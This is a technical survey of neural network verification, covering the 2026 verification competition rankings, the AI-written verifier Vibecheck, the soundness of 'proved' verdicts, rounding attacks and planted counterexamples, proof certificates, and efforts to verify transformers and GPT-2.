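Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI model what to build instead of writing the code oneself. Bak described the project in *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*, published in July 2026.

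The language model wrote Vibecheck but is not used in its proofs. Vibecheck uses the same kinds of techniques as other verifiers, including bound propagation, α-CROWN-style tuning of slopes, and MILP. Like several other entrants, it also uses zonotopes and star sets to describe sets of possible values.

A zonotope uses the same kind of linear expressions in shared variables as VeryDiff. In the running example, where both sums lie between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is always within 0.5 of z/2 + 0.5, so a zonotope introduces one new variable, between −1 and 1, for each neuron's error:

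a = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e₁

b = (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.5 + 0.5e₂

Adding them gives y = x₁ + 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, which is at most 3. This is the same bound that CROWN finds, because x₂ again cancels. A star set is more precise because it also stores linear constraints on the shared variables. For example, it can include the constraint that a is never negative, which the zonotope's expression for a does not guarantee. However, finding the range of a neuron may then require solving a linear program.

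For instances that need splitting, Vibecheck has a branch-and-bound solver that runs on the GPU. Its developers describe this solver as "maybe new".

Vibecheck solved 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN and 429 more than PyRAT, with no incorrect results on record. α,β-CROWN builds on a series of papers that began with CROWN in 2018, and nine people worked on its 2026 entry. Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, an older verifier of Bak's that they updated for the competition with Eli Pregerson. They did far better with Vibecheck than with nnenum, which came eleventh, but nnenum was at a disadvantage because it ran without a GPU.

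This is limited evidence about AI agents, for two reasons. Nearly all the methods were already published, and α,β-CROWN's code is public, so the agent's main achievement was probably to implement and combine known methods quickly. The agent's users were also experts. Bak has helped organise the competition for years and proposed or co-proposed three of the benchmarks.

Vibecheck's result on the extended track is some evidence that the agent, which had two months to experiment, did not simply fit its program to familiar benchmarks. Four of the track's six benchmarks came only in a file format that was new in 2026, and Vibecheck scored 574 out of 600. Since no tool can score more than 100 on a benchmark, it must have earned at least 74% of the best tool's points on each benchmark. A test on problems that its developers had never seen would be more convincing, since teams could study these networks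 before submitting too.

Researchers have tested merged neurons and several trained branching rules only in verifiers that are now far behind the leaders, because adding an idea to a leading tool, or building a new one around it, takes so much programming. If two experts can take two months to build a tool that comes within 3% of the winner's score, lack of programming time is no longer a good reason not to test these ideas in competitive verifiers.

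### What the ranking says about logic and learning

The competition cannot show whether logic solvers scale worse than hybrid methods, because no purely logical solver took part. Marabou, which combines an SMT solver's search with bound propagation, came second in 2023 but did not enter in 2025 or 2026, although its team's benchmark on distribution shifts is still in the regular track. Teams may stay away for many reasons, so Marabou's absence is weak evidence that its method has fallen behind. The gap between Marabou and the leading tools on ACAS Xu is stronger evidence.

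Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools again combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. That description leaves out the conflict learning and MILP that α,β-CROWN also uses.

NeuralSAT, which combines conflict learning with bounds, is the closest entrant to a logic solver. Its developers, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, report in a 2025 paper that it came fourth in 2023 and second in 2024. It came second again in 2025 and fourth in 2026. Its code may not have changed between the last two competitions, because Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition lists the same version as the 2026 entry. If so, it fell because of changes among the other entrants. Vibecheck was new, and PyRAT, which had run without a GPU in 2025, switched to a machine with one.

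In 2026, NeuralSAT proved 53 more properties than PyRAT, the third-placed tool, but it found 95 fewer counterexamples and had 94 incorrect results, each carrying the 150-point penalty. Conflict learning helps to close branches, so it should mainly increase the number of proofs, where NeuralSAT ranked third. But α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved over 300 more properties than NeuralSAT, and nobody ran NeuralSAT with learning switched off. The results can't isolate the effect of learning because the competition compares whole tools, whose bounds, code and settings differ as much as their use of logic.

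None of the tool descriptions mentions a trained model for choosing splits. NeuralSAT's entry cites a paper by its developers, *Verifying neural networks with reinforcement learning*, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS has accepted for 2026, but the competition probably did not test that work because the submitted code apparently dates from 2025. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, came tenth. It draws on ABONN's tree search and on Ren and colleagues' method for skipping bounds. Its rank is weak evidence about either idea, because ACT took part in only half of the benchmarks and Ren and colleagues had measured their gains inside α,β-CROWN.

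The extended track concerns flexibility, a traditional strength of logic solvers. The new file format lets users directly write properties that compare two inputs, as Katz and colleagues did with Reluplex, or that involve several networks. PyRAT's developers found that zonotopes suit these properties well, because shared variables keep track of how the inputs and networks are related. α,β-CROWN got the full 600 points, so no other tool beat it on any of the six benchmarks. However, the score is relative, and α,β-CROWN would have got the same score if it had solved only a few instances of each benchmark and the other tools had solved even fewer.

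### Who sets the problems

The teams behind the 2026 tools proposed 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven, one of them with collaborators elsewhere, and Bak's group at Stony Brook proposed three. A team is unlikely to propose a network that its own tool cannot load, while its rivals may first have to add support for an unfamiliar type of layer. This is not necessarily unfair. Filtering out easy images made the α,β-CROWN team's benchmarks harder for every tool, and the team's SoundnessBench is designed to expose unsound verifiers, including its own.

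Voting probably has a larger effect. Participants have little reason to vote for a benchmark that their tools cannot handle, so a network far beyond current methods is unlikely to reach the regular track. The 94% is therefore a success rate on problems that at least half of the participants wanted to attempt. Kaulen's benchmark of networks with certified training is a partial exception, because he deliberately included 18 instances that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

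Tuning for each benchmark also affects the ranking, so the tools may rank differently on a new network. NNV's team, for instance, chooses its method according to the size of the network and its inputs. NeuralSAT's developers say they do no tuning, which makes its fourth place more impressive. The organisers have listed less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

Comparisons between years are weaker still. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks and seven ranked tools in 2025 to 24 benchmarks and 13 ranked tools in 2026. Every score depends on the best tool entered that year, so a tool can lose points without getting any worse. The organisers are considering a set of benchmarks to track progress from year to year. Until they have one, results on a fixed benchmark such as ACAS Xu are the best guide to the field's progress.

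### Tools that solve different instances

A ranking by total score can hide that a lower-placed tool solves instances the winner cannot. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of König's thesis at Leiden University, therefore measures what each tool adds to the others. Its measures include the marginal contribution, which is the number of instances that would go unsolved without the tool, and the Shapley value, which averages what the tool adds over every order in which the tools could be combined.

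Suppose tool A solves instances 1 to 6 and tool B solves instances 5 to 8. A's marginal contribution is 4 and B's is 2, because both solve instances 5 and 6. If A is counted first, it adds 6 and B adds 2. If B is counted first, each adds 4. The Shapley value averages over both orders, giving 5 for A and 3 for B, which splits the credit for the two shared instances equally. The difference between the two measures matters when two tools are nearly identical, because each then has a marginal contribution close to zero even though removing both would be a serious loss.

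The 2026 totals leave less room among the top tools for the strong complementarity that König found. α,β-CROWN left 209 of the 3,373 instances unsolved, so all the other tools together could add at most 6%. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck must have solved at least 2,899 of the same instances. It is not certain that any tool solved an instance that α,β-CROWN missed. α,β-CROWN scored 56 points below the maximum, but its one incorrect result may explain much of that gap, since a single penalty can lower the score by 50 points in a benchmark of 30 instances.

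The lower-ranked tools clearly differ in which problems they handle well. PyRAT did well on VGG-16 but not on LSNC-ReLU, and Bright does well on the networks it supports but cannot read many others. König's tests used default settings, so they are closer to an ordinary user's situation than the competition is. A second verifier may therefore add little to a well-tuned α,β-CROWN on the competition's benchmarks, but it may help much more when someone has an unfamiliar network and no expert to adjust the settings.

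## Whether a "proved" verdict can be trusted

The competition gives a tool full points for a proof that no other tool refutes, but nobody checks the proof. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that single input. A "proved" verdict covers infinitely many inputs and usually comes with no evidence. The verifier may have closed half a million branches to reach it, and a wrong bound in any one of them could cause it to miss a real counterexample.

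### What can go wrong

The most obvious risk is a programming error. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proved, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that these verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

Rounding can also produce a false proof in code that has no bugs. Suppose a verifier must prove that y is at most 2.5, the true maximum is 2.504, and the computer keeps only three digits. The computer stores the maximum as 2.50, so the verifier reports "proved". Real computers keep 7 or 16 digits, but a verifier performs millions of operations, and the errors can add up.

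The network also rounds when it runs, so its output can differ from the one in the proof. For example, (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 equals x in exact arithmetic. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, it gives 0 when x is 1, because 16,777,217 has too many binary digits to store exactly. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network. The differences are usually tiny because trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but they can change the predicted class when two classes have almost equal scores.

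Verifiers usually check a translation of the network into a standard file format called ONNX, rather than the original network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. The ONNX documentation explains convolution, the main operation in image networks, as an operation that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". If the translation is wrong or the verifier misinterprets it, the proof may be correct but about a different network.

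The file that states the property is another source of mistakes. Users must write the negation of what they want to prove, and the robustness property of one small image can take a couple of thousand lines. A user who types y ≥ 25 instead of y ≥ 2.5 will get a correct proof of a useless property. Until 2026, VNN-LIB, the format for these files, had no well-defined syntax, and tools differed slightly in what they accepted. Ladner and colleagues report that the new version has a formal grammar and strict types, which should remove the differences between tools but not the typing mistakes.

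One way to account for differences between the network and its implementation is to verify the program that will run. General-purpose software verifiers can do this, and can account for rounding, but only for networks of up to a few hundred neurons.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

Some verification methods compute a certified radius, a distance from the original input within which the class is guaranteed not to change. If rounding makes this radius slightly too large, there is a thin shell just inside it where the guarantee may be false. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, built an attack that searches this shell:

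1. Find the direction in which the class changes soonest. Near any input a ReLU network is linear, so this direction is easy to calculate, and the attack updates it in small steps as neurons switch on or off.
2. Move in that direction to the edge of the certified radius.
3. Try many of the neighbouring values that the computer can represent, and run the network on each.

Ordinary attacks miss these inputs because the inputs may lie inside the radius by a margin visible only in the thirteenth decimal place. This attack works on unmodified networks and inputs, while earlier demonstrations used specially built ones.

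The attack succeeded on more than 50% of random linear classifiers, up to 23% of images for a linear digit classifier, and up to 15% for a neural network whose radii came from β-CROWN. These figures probably overstate how many certificates are false, because the computer also rounds when it measures the distance between two images. Some of the successful images may really lie just outside the radius. When Jin and colleagues counted only images that were certainly inside it, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

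Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not a sound remedy in general. The error depends on the number of inputs and operations, and in some cases their attack still worked after they had subtracted 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic instead, in which the computer rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the three-digit example, it would store the maximum as 2.51 and leave the property undecided.

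PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. They entered it in the 2026 competition on a machine with a GPU, so it is unclear how many of its results there are covered by that claim.

### Incorrect results in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition had at least one incorrect result in the regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
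|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts measure soundness poorly because they mix two failures. One is a false proof, where a tool reports "proved" but another tool has a valid counterexample. The other is a claimed counterexample that is missing or fails the organisers' check. A bad counterexample is much less dangerous because anyone can detect the error by running the network on it.

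Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so most of its 955 errors were probably not false proofs. α,β-CROWN's single error was probably not a false proof either, because the organisers list the correct answer for that instance as unknown. The answer would be known if another tool had found a valid counterexample.

NeuralSAT's 94 penalised results are harder to interpret. Its code apparently dates from 2025, before the organisers tightened their check, so some of these results may be counterexamples that would have passed a year earlier. The penalties reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks. If the organisers had treated the 94 results as undecided, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 points and finished third instead of fourth.

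A tool can have few incorrect results and still be unsound. SobolBox infers its "proved" verdicts from samples, yet 204 of them were accepted and it had only two incorrect results. On cGAN it "proved" nine properties, one more than any other tool, and the organisers counted all nine as correct because nobody had a counterexample.

ACT's results on vision transformers are more worrying. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN managed 123 and no other tool more than 111. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received the full 100 points and α,β-CROWN only 61.5. ACT may have found a much better method for these networks, but it proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. Marabou's perfect score on the same vision transformer benchmark also turned out to be unsound in 2023. Without a way to check the proofs, the organisers cannot tell whether ACT's result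 comes from a better method or a bug.

### When opposite answers were both correct

Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples that only just break a property. Earlier competitions therefore accepted a counterexample if it missed the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that under this rule, opposite answers could both count as correct.

In the running example, the output y is at most 2 when x₁ is at most 1, so the property "y is below 2.00001" is true. If the tolerance is 0.0001, a tool could submit x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0 as a counterexample, which gives y = 2.0002. This input breaks the property but lies outside the permitted region. The organisers would have accepted it, even though another tool had correctly proved the property.

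Since 2026 the input must lie exactly within the region. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and compare the output with the property. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer no longer counts as evidence against a tool that reported a proof.

Opposite answers can therefore still both earn points. In the example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 gives y = 2, which is within 0.0001 of breaking the property. A tool that submits this input gets ten points, and so does a tool that proves the property. However, a near miss can no longer lead to a penalty for a correct proof, which is the important improvement.

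The reference program also rounds, so the verdict on a very close case may depend on which version of the program the organisers chose. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this and call the rule a compromise. The rule makes the results reproducible but cannot determine what the network would output on other hardware.

### Planting counterexamples

A better test of soundness uses properties whose answers are known in advance. Edoardo Manino built SAT ReLU for this purpose from 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not. SAT ReLU encodes each formula as a network with one hidden layer, much like the one in the NP-completeness proof. In 2026, four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave the right answer on all 100. But these networks use only a few basic operations, so they test only a small part of a verifier's code.

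For SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain inputs chosen in advance while classifying everything around them correctly. Because these two aims conflict, they adjusted the training in two ways. They stopped pushing a chosen input towards the wrong class once that class's score led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the input easier to find. They also trained each network against attacks from the last 300 rounds, because training only on the newest attacks tended to undo earlier progress.

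They then attacked each network from 1,000 starting points, with 5,000 steps each, and ran a second set of attacks. They discarded every planted counterexample in a region where any attack succeeded, which left 206. In the two networks they measured, the average distance from a planted input to a correctly classified one was less than 0.001, while the regions had radii of 0.5 and 0.2.

Any "proved" verdict on one of these 206 instances is false. The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the percentages Zhou and colleagues report. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not read the transformers, which account for 20 of the counterexamples.

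| Verifier | False proofs | Instances tested |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

All the false proofs came from networks with average pooling, a curved activation function or a transformer architecture. None involved an ordinary ReLU network, although such networks had 137 of the planted counterexamples. This suggests that the most heavily used code is fairly reliable and that the risk is greatest when a tool begins to support something new. Counts of zero false proofs are weaker evidence, because a verifier that times out cannot give a false proof. PyRAT, for instance, proved only 12.5% of the ordinary instances on one type of network.

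α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds, and it contained a mistake in average pooling. This operation moves a small window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When a network used a different step, the library silently bounded the wrong calculation. Its developers fixed the mistake after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect its connection to Gurobi.

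The shared mistake also weakens the common check of running two verifiers and comparing their verdicts, because two verifiers that use the same library can both wrongly return "proved". SuperSimple builds on auto_LiRPA too, so a user who wants an independent check needs a tool with separate code for computing bounds.

SoundnessBench joined the competition in 2025. Kaulen and colleagues reported that every instance that year had a counterexample, so a team that knew this could avoid false proofs by never reporting "proved" on the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary instances to prevent this. The 2026 version again includes some instances that tools can prove, and five tools each proved 14 of its 60 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 others and Vibecheck to 39, so the leading tools have become good at finding the kind of counterexample that the benchmark is meant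 to hide.

ACT uses a simpler test that needs no planted counterexample. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies within the computed bounds. If a neuron's upper bound is 2 and a sample gives 2.3, there must be a bug. This test would probably have caught the average-pooling mistake. But passing it doesn't prove that there are no bugs, and ACT still had ten incorrect results.

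### Recording a proof in Marabou

A proof certificate lets someone check a particular proof without trusting the verifier. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), and at the time knew of no other neural network verifier that produced them.

Their example is a network with two neurons in a row, p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and q = ReLU(−2p), whose output y equals q. The input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, and x₂ between −1 and 1. The task is to prove that y is never between 0.25 and 0.5. Marabou splits on p, and then on q where it has to, which gives three leaves:

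| Leaf | What the case requires | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| p off | x₁ − x₂ is at most 0 | x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 |
| p on, q off | y is 0 | y has to be at least 0.25 |
| p on, q on | q's sum is at least 0 | q's sum is at most −2 |

The contradiction in the last leaf is less obvious than the others. Let s be p's sum and t be q's sum. When both neurons are on, three of the equations are t = −2p, p = s and s = x₁ − x₂. Multiply them by 1, −2 and −2, and add the results:

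t − 2p − 2s = −2p − 2s − 2x₁ + 2x₂.

The terms with p and s cancel, leaving t = −2x₁ + 2x₂. Since x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ is at most 1, t is at most −2. But q can be on only if t is at least 0, so no input reaches this leaf.

The certificate for the leaf is the multipliers 1, −2 and −2. By Farkas' lemma, every contradictory leaf has such multipliers. Simplex works by adding multiples of equations to one another, so it finds the multipliers as it runs, and Marabou only has to record them.

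The complete certificate is the tree of splits with a short proof like this at each leaf. It may also need lemmas, which are proofs of tighter ranges that the solver derived. In the original running example, the solver closes the case where a is off without splitting on b, because b is at most 2. That limit depends on how a ReLU works, not just on the linear equations, so the certificate has to justify it separately.

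A separate program, the checker, can then go through the certificate:

1. It builds the equations from the network and the property.
2. It confirms that each split covers both cases of a neuron, so that the leaves together cover every input.
3. It confirms each lemma.
4. At each leaf, it multiplies and adds the equations as instructed and confirms that the result contradicts the ranges.

If a bug had made Marabou record the multipliers 1, 0 and 0 for the last leaf, the checker would get only t = −2p, which means that t is at most 0. This does not contradict the requirement that t is at least 0, so the checker would reject the proof. A solver bug can therefore cause the checker to reject a true result, but a correct checker will still not accept an invalid proof.

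The checker doesn't need to search, so it can be much shorter than the solver and easier to inspect. It can also use exact fractions to avoid rounding. This is slow, but the checker does each calculation only once.

Isac and colleagues tested proof recording on the ACAS Xu networks. It added 5.7% to the running time on average and worked in almost all cases. Checking a proof was usually considerably faster than solving the original problem. The overhead is small, but these networks have only 300 neurons each. The method covers piecewise-linear activation functions, such as the ReLU, but not curved ones. It also depends on the simplex algorithm, so it cannot check proofs from most other tools.

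### Certificates for the fastest verifiers

In principle, bound propagation could produce certificates too. The slopes α and multipliers β that α,β-CROWN tunes serve the same purpose as the multipliers in Farkas' lemma, since any permitted values give a valid bound. A verifier could save the final values for each closed branch. The checker would then run one backward pass per branch, with safe rounding and no gradient descent. It would also have to confirm the ranges of the hidden neurons, which the backward pass relies on.

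The main obstacle is probably the size of the certificates. β-CROWN needed about 510,000 branches per property in Wang and colleagues' tests, and roughly half of them would be leaves. If each leaf needed an eight-byte number for each of a network's 3,000 neurons, one certificate would take about 6 gigabytes. A verifier could save only the splits and leave the checker to find the multipliers, but then the checker would have to repeat much of the work.

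Research on certificates is expanding beyond Marabou. Ladner and colleagues cite *Generating and checking DNN verification proofs*, a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers, as well as the work that combines certificates with merged neurons. They also describe requiring competition tools to produce proofs as a long-term goal. None of the 2026 tool descriptions mentions certificates as a feature.

### Does it matter how a proof was found?

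The record gives no reason to trust a verifier more just because its method comes from logic. Some people argue that only purely logical methods give trustworthy proofs, because each step follows a fixed rule and no part of the method comes from data, but a program can carry out a sound method incorrectly. Reluplex used sound rules but rounded arithmetic. In the SoundnessBench tests, the 2023 version of Marabou, the tool closest to a traditional logic solver, had the most false proofs. Vibecheck, which an AI agent wrote, had no incorrect results in the 2026 competition, though that doesn't prove it sound.

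Once a proof's certificate has been checked, it doesn't matter how the proof was produced. A learned rule may have chosen the splits, gradient descent may have tuned the multipliers, and an AI agent may have written all the code. The checker accepts the proof only if every leaf is contradictory and the leaves cover every input. Developers can therefore change a hybrid verifier freely, because the checker will reject certificates that are wrong as a result of their mistakes.

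The argument for logic is stronger as a description of current practice. The certificates whose overhead has been measured come from a simplex-based solver and cover networks of 300 neurons. For VGG-16 or a vision transformer, users must rely on the verifier's code and its record in tests. They currently have to choose between a proof that someone else can check and a proof about a large network. This limitation comes from what developers have built so far, and there is no known reason why bound propagation could not offer both.

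Certificates also have general limits. Methods that only sample inputs can't produce one, because they have no proof to record. If the verifier analysed a surrogate, the certificate must include the bound on the surrogate's error. The checker itself must be correct, and it must read the same network and property that the user intends. If the proof assumes exact arithmetic, even a perfect certificate doesn't establish what the network will do on a real processor when two classes are nearly tied.

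Even so, certificates would settle many cases that now depend on guesswork. If the competition had required them in 2026, the organisers could have checked ACT's 200 transformer proofs instead of waiting for someone to find a counterexample.

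## What has been proved about transformers and language models

The 200 proofs that ACT reported are about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, such as patches of an image or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. An operation called attention then updates each list using information from the others. Attention is much harder to bound than a ReLU, so the transformers in the competition are far smaller than the largest image classifiers in it.

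### Why attention is harder to bound

Attention takes three steps:

1. The network computes a score for each pair of tokens. It multiplies numbers derived from one token by numbers derived from the other and adds up the products.
2. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total.
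3. Each token receives a weighted average of values derived from all the tokens.

The first and last steps multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network only multiplies such numbers by fixed weights. Suppose p and q can each be anything from −1 to 1. One valid pair of linear bounds on their product is

p + q − 1 ≤ pq ≤ p − q + 1.

When p and q are both 0, the product is 0, but these bounds allow anything from −1 to 1. Another valid lower bound is −p − q − 1, and any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also valid. A verifier can therefore tune the weights, much as α-CROWN tunes its slopes. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) constructs adjustable bounds for transformers by interpolating between known bounds in this way. The method verified many instances that earlier methods could not, and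 its advantage in computing ranges grew with network depth.

Softmax adds a division, and bounding its numerator and denominator separately gives loose results. For two tokens whose scores each lie between −1 and 1, this method bounds the first weight between 0.07 and 3.69, while the true range is 0.12 to 0.88. Even the true ranges are too loose if the verifier treats the two weights as unrelated. If both tokens carry the value 1, their weighted average is exactly 1 because the weights sum to 1, but separate ranges allow anything from 0.24 to 1.76.

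Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If the verifier has only proved that the standard deviation lies between 0.1 and 2, the division could multiply an existing error by 0.5 to 10. Since this happens in every layer, the bounds can become useless within a few layers.

### Splitting products and curves

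Splitting a ReLU removes the relaxation's error at that neuron, because each case is exactly linear, but splitting a product only reduces the error. In the example with p and q, the tightest linear bounds are off by at most 1. If the verifier splits the range of p at 0, the error in each half is at most 0.5, and another split halves it again. The cases never become exact, so the verifier has to keep splitting until the bounds are tight enough, which can take a very long time if the property only just holds.

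The verifier also has to choose where to cut. The obvious place to cut a ReLU is at zero, but a product or a curve has no obvious place. Cutting p at 0.8 would leave an error of up to 0.9 in one part and 0.1 in the other. GenBaB, a component of α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions, including products and S-shaped curves. It computes good cutting points in advance and looks them up during the proof.

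Such splitting is also useful outside transformers. In the competition's ml4acopf benchmark, a network predicts how to run a power grid, and the verifier checks how badly the prediction can violate the grid's limits. The equations contain squares and sines. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances and Vibecheck solved 66, but the results don't show how much GenBaB contributed.

### The competition's vision transformers

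The ViT benchmark, which the α,β-CROWN team based on its work on GenBaB, contains two image classifiers for CIFAR-10. Ladner and colleagues list them at 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Both have three attention heads, which are copies of the attention operation that run side by side. One network has two layers and divides an image into only 4 patches, and the other has three layers and divides it into 16. They classify about 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly.

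The benchmark's transformers use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Once a network is trained, batch normalisation only multiplies by and adds fixed constants, so it is linear and causes no relaxation error. The benchmark therefore leaves out one of the operations that make ordinary transformers hard to verify.

Each pixel can change by up to 1/255, and the limit is 100 seconds per image. These are the 2026 results on the 200 instances:

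| Tool | Reported as proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 100% |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 61.5% |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 55.5% |
| PyRAT | 70 | 35% |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 31.5% |
| n2v | 20 | 10% |

The team had removed images on which an attack succeeded, as well as the easy ones. This makes ACT's score even harder to interpret, because a tool that always returned "proved" would probably also get close to full marks. α,β-CROWN reached 61.5%, compared with 80% on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which has the same time limit and a similar filter but uses ReLU networks with around 40 times as many parameters.

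### A small classifier behind a language model

SafeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, comes closer to language, but the verifier never analyses a language model. Marco Casadio and three colleagues built it around two tasks. One is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other is to sort medical questions to help prevent a chatbot from giving harmful advice.

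Casadio's team prepared each instance as follows:

1. They took a sentence and produced variants with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by asking a language model to rephrase it.
2. They used another language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each variant into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The benchmark uses 30 numbers per sentence.
3. They drew the smallest box around the embeddings of all the variants.

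The verifier then checks whether the small classifier assigns every point in the box to the right class. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

Neither a proof nor a counterexample applies directly to sentences. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new paraphrase may have an embedding outside it. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence with that embedding. Casadio's team suggests using verified classifiers to filter the input to a larger model. This is sensible, but the guarantee depends on Sentence-BERT placing similar sentences close together, which nobody has proved.

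### From small models to GPT-2

Researchers have been trying to verify language models for several years. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) adapted zonotopes to enclose several kinds of perturbation in transformers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses zonotopes, through the verifier CORA, and its method is sound but incomplete.

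One obstacle is memory. A bound-propagation tool stores a coefficient for every pair of an input and a neuron it is bounding. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, represents each token with 768 numbers. For a text of 100 tokens, bounding one layer's 76,800 numbers in terms of the 76,800 inputs takes 5.9 billion coefficients, or about 24 gigabytes. That would fill the largest graphics card in the competition, and the verifier needs coefficients for both upper and lower bounds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* takes two techniques used to train large models, which split large matrices across several processors, and adapts them to α,β-CROWN. This helps with memory but does not tighten the bounds.

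*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which is over 1,600 times as large as the competition's vision transformers. The certified property is that small changes to a text's embeddings do not change the model's top-ranked next token. The method builds a zonotope from the network's derivatives and uses a safety multiplier, which apparently widens the allowance for error. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 texts at a radius of 0.002, but some certificates were unsound. With a multiplier of 2, the share fell to 40%, and no certificate failed in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model.

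These certificates are not proofs in the sense used for ReLU networks. A sound method would derive its allowance for error from the network, but here the evidence that 2 is large enough is that nobody has found a failure. The 450 tests are also weaker evidence than 450 independent tests would be, because they use the same 150 texts at three radii.

NeuralSAT's developers are working on the same problem. Their September 2026 paper *ZonoGPT*, which Ladner and colleagues cite, is subtitled "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is a type of shape, such as a zonotope, that a verifier uses to enclose a network's possible values.

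Even a sound proof of this kind for GPT-2 would cover a small part of what people want to know. Replacing a word probably moves its embedding much further than 0.002, and a user can type any text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. The model also generates one token at a time and adds each to the input for the next, so a proof about a whole answer has to cover every sequence of tokens the model could generate.

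*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a surrogate for this step-by-step process. A weighted automaton reads a text one symbol at a time, moves between a limited number of states and assigns the text a number, such as its probability. The method first rewrites a restricted type of transformer as a network that processes tokens in order, then fits an automaton to that network. Another algorithm uses only samples of a model's output to test, at a chosen confidence level, whether the model is close to some automaton.

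An automaton that is close to a language model only on average is a weak basis for claiming that the model is safe. If their probabilities may differ by 1% in total, the model could produce harmful text 1% of the time even if the automaton never does.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its answers. A correct explanation can also shorten a proof about the network's performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) showed this for small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers.

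A network that finds the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 has about 16.8 million possible inputs. A program can run the network on all of them to find its exact accuracy, but each extra number multiplies the work by 64. Suppose we know that the network's attention gives the most weight to the largest number, and that the rest of the network copies that number to the output. A proof can then check that larger numbers get higher scores, which takes only 4,096 comparisons between pairs, and that the copying works for each of the 64 numbers. It must also put an upper bound on how much the smaller numbers can interfere.

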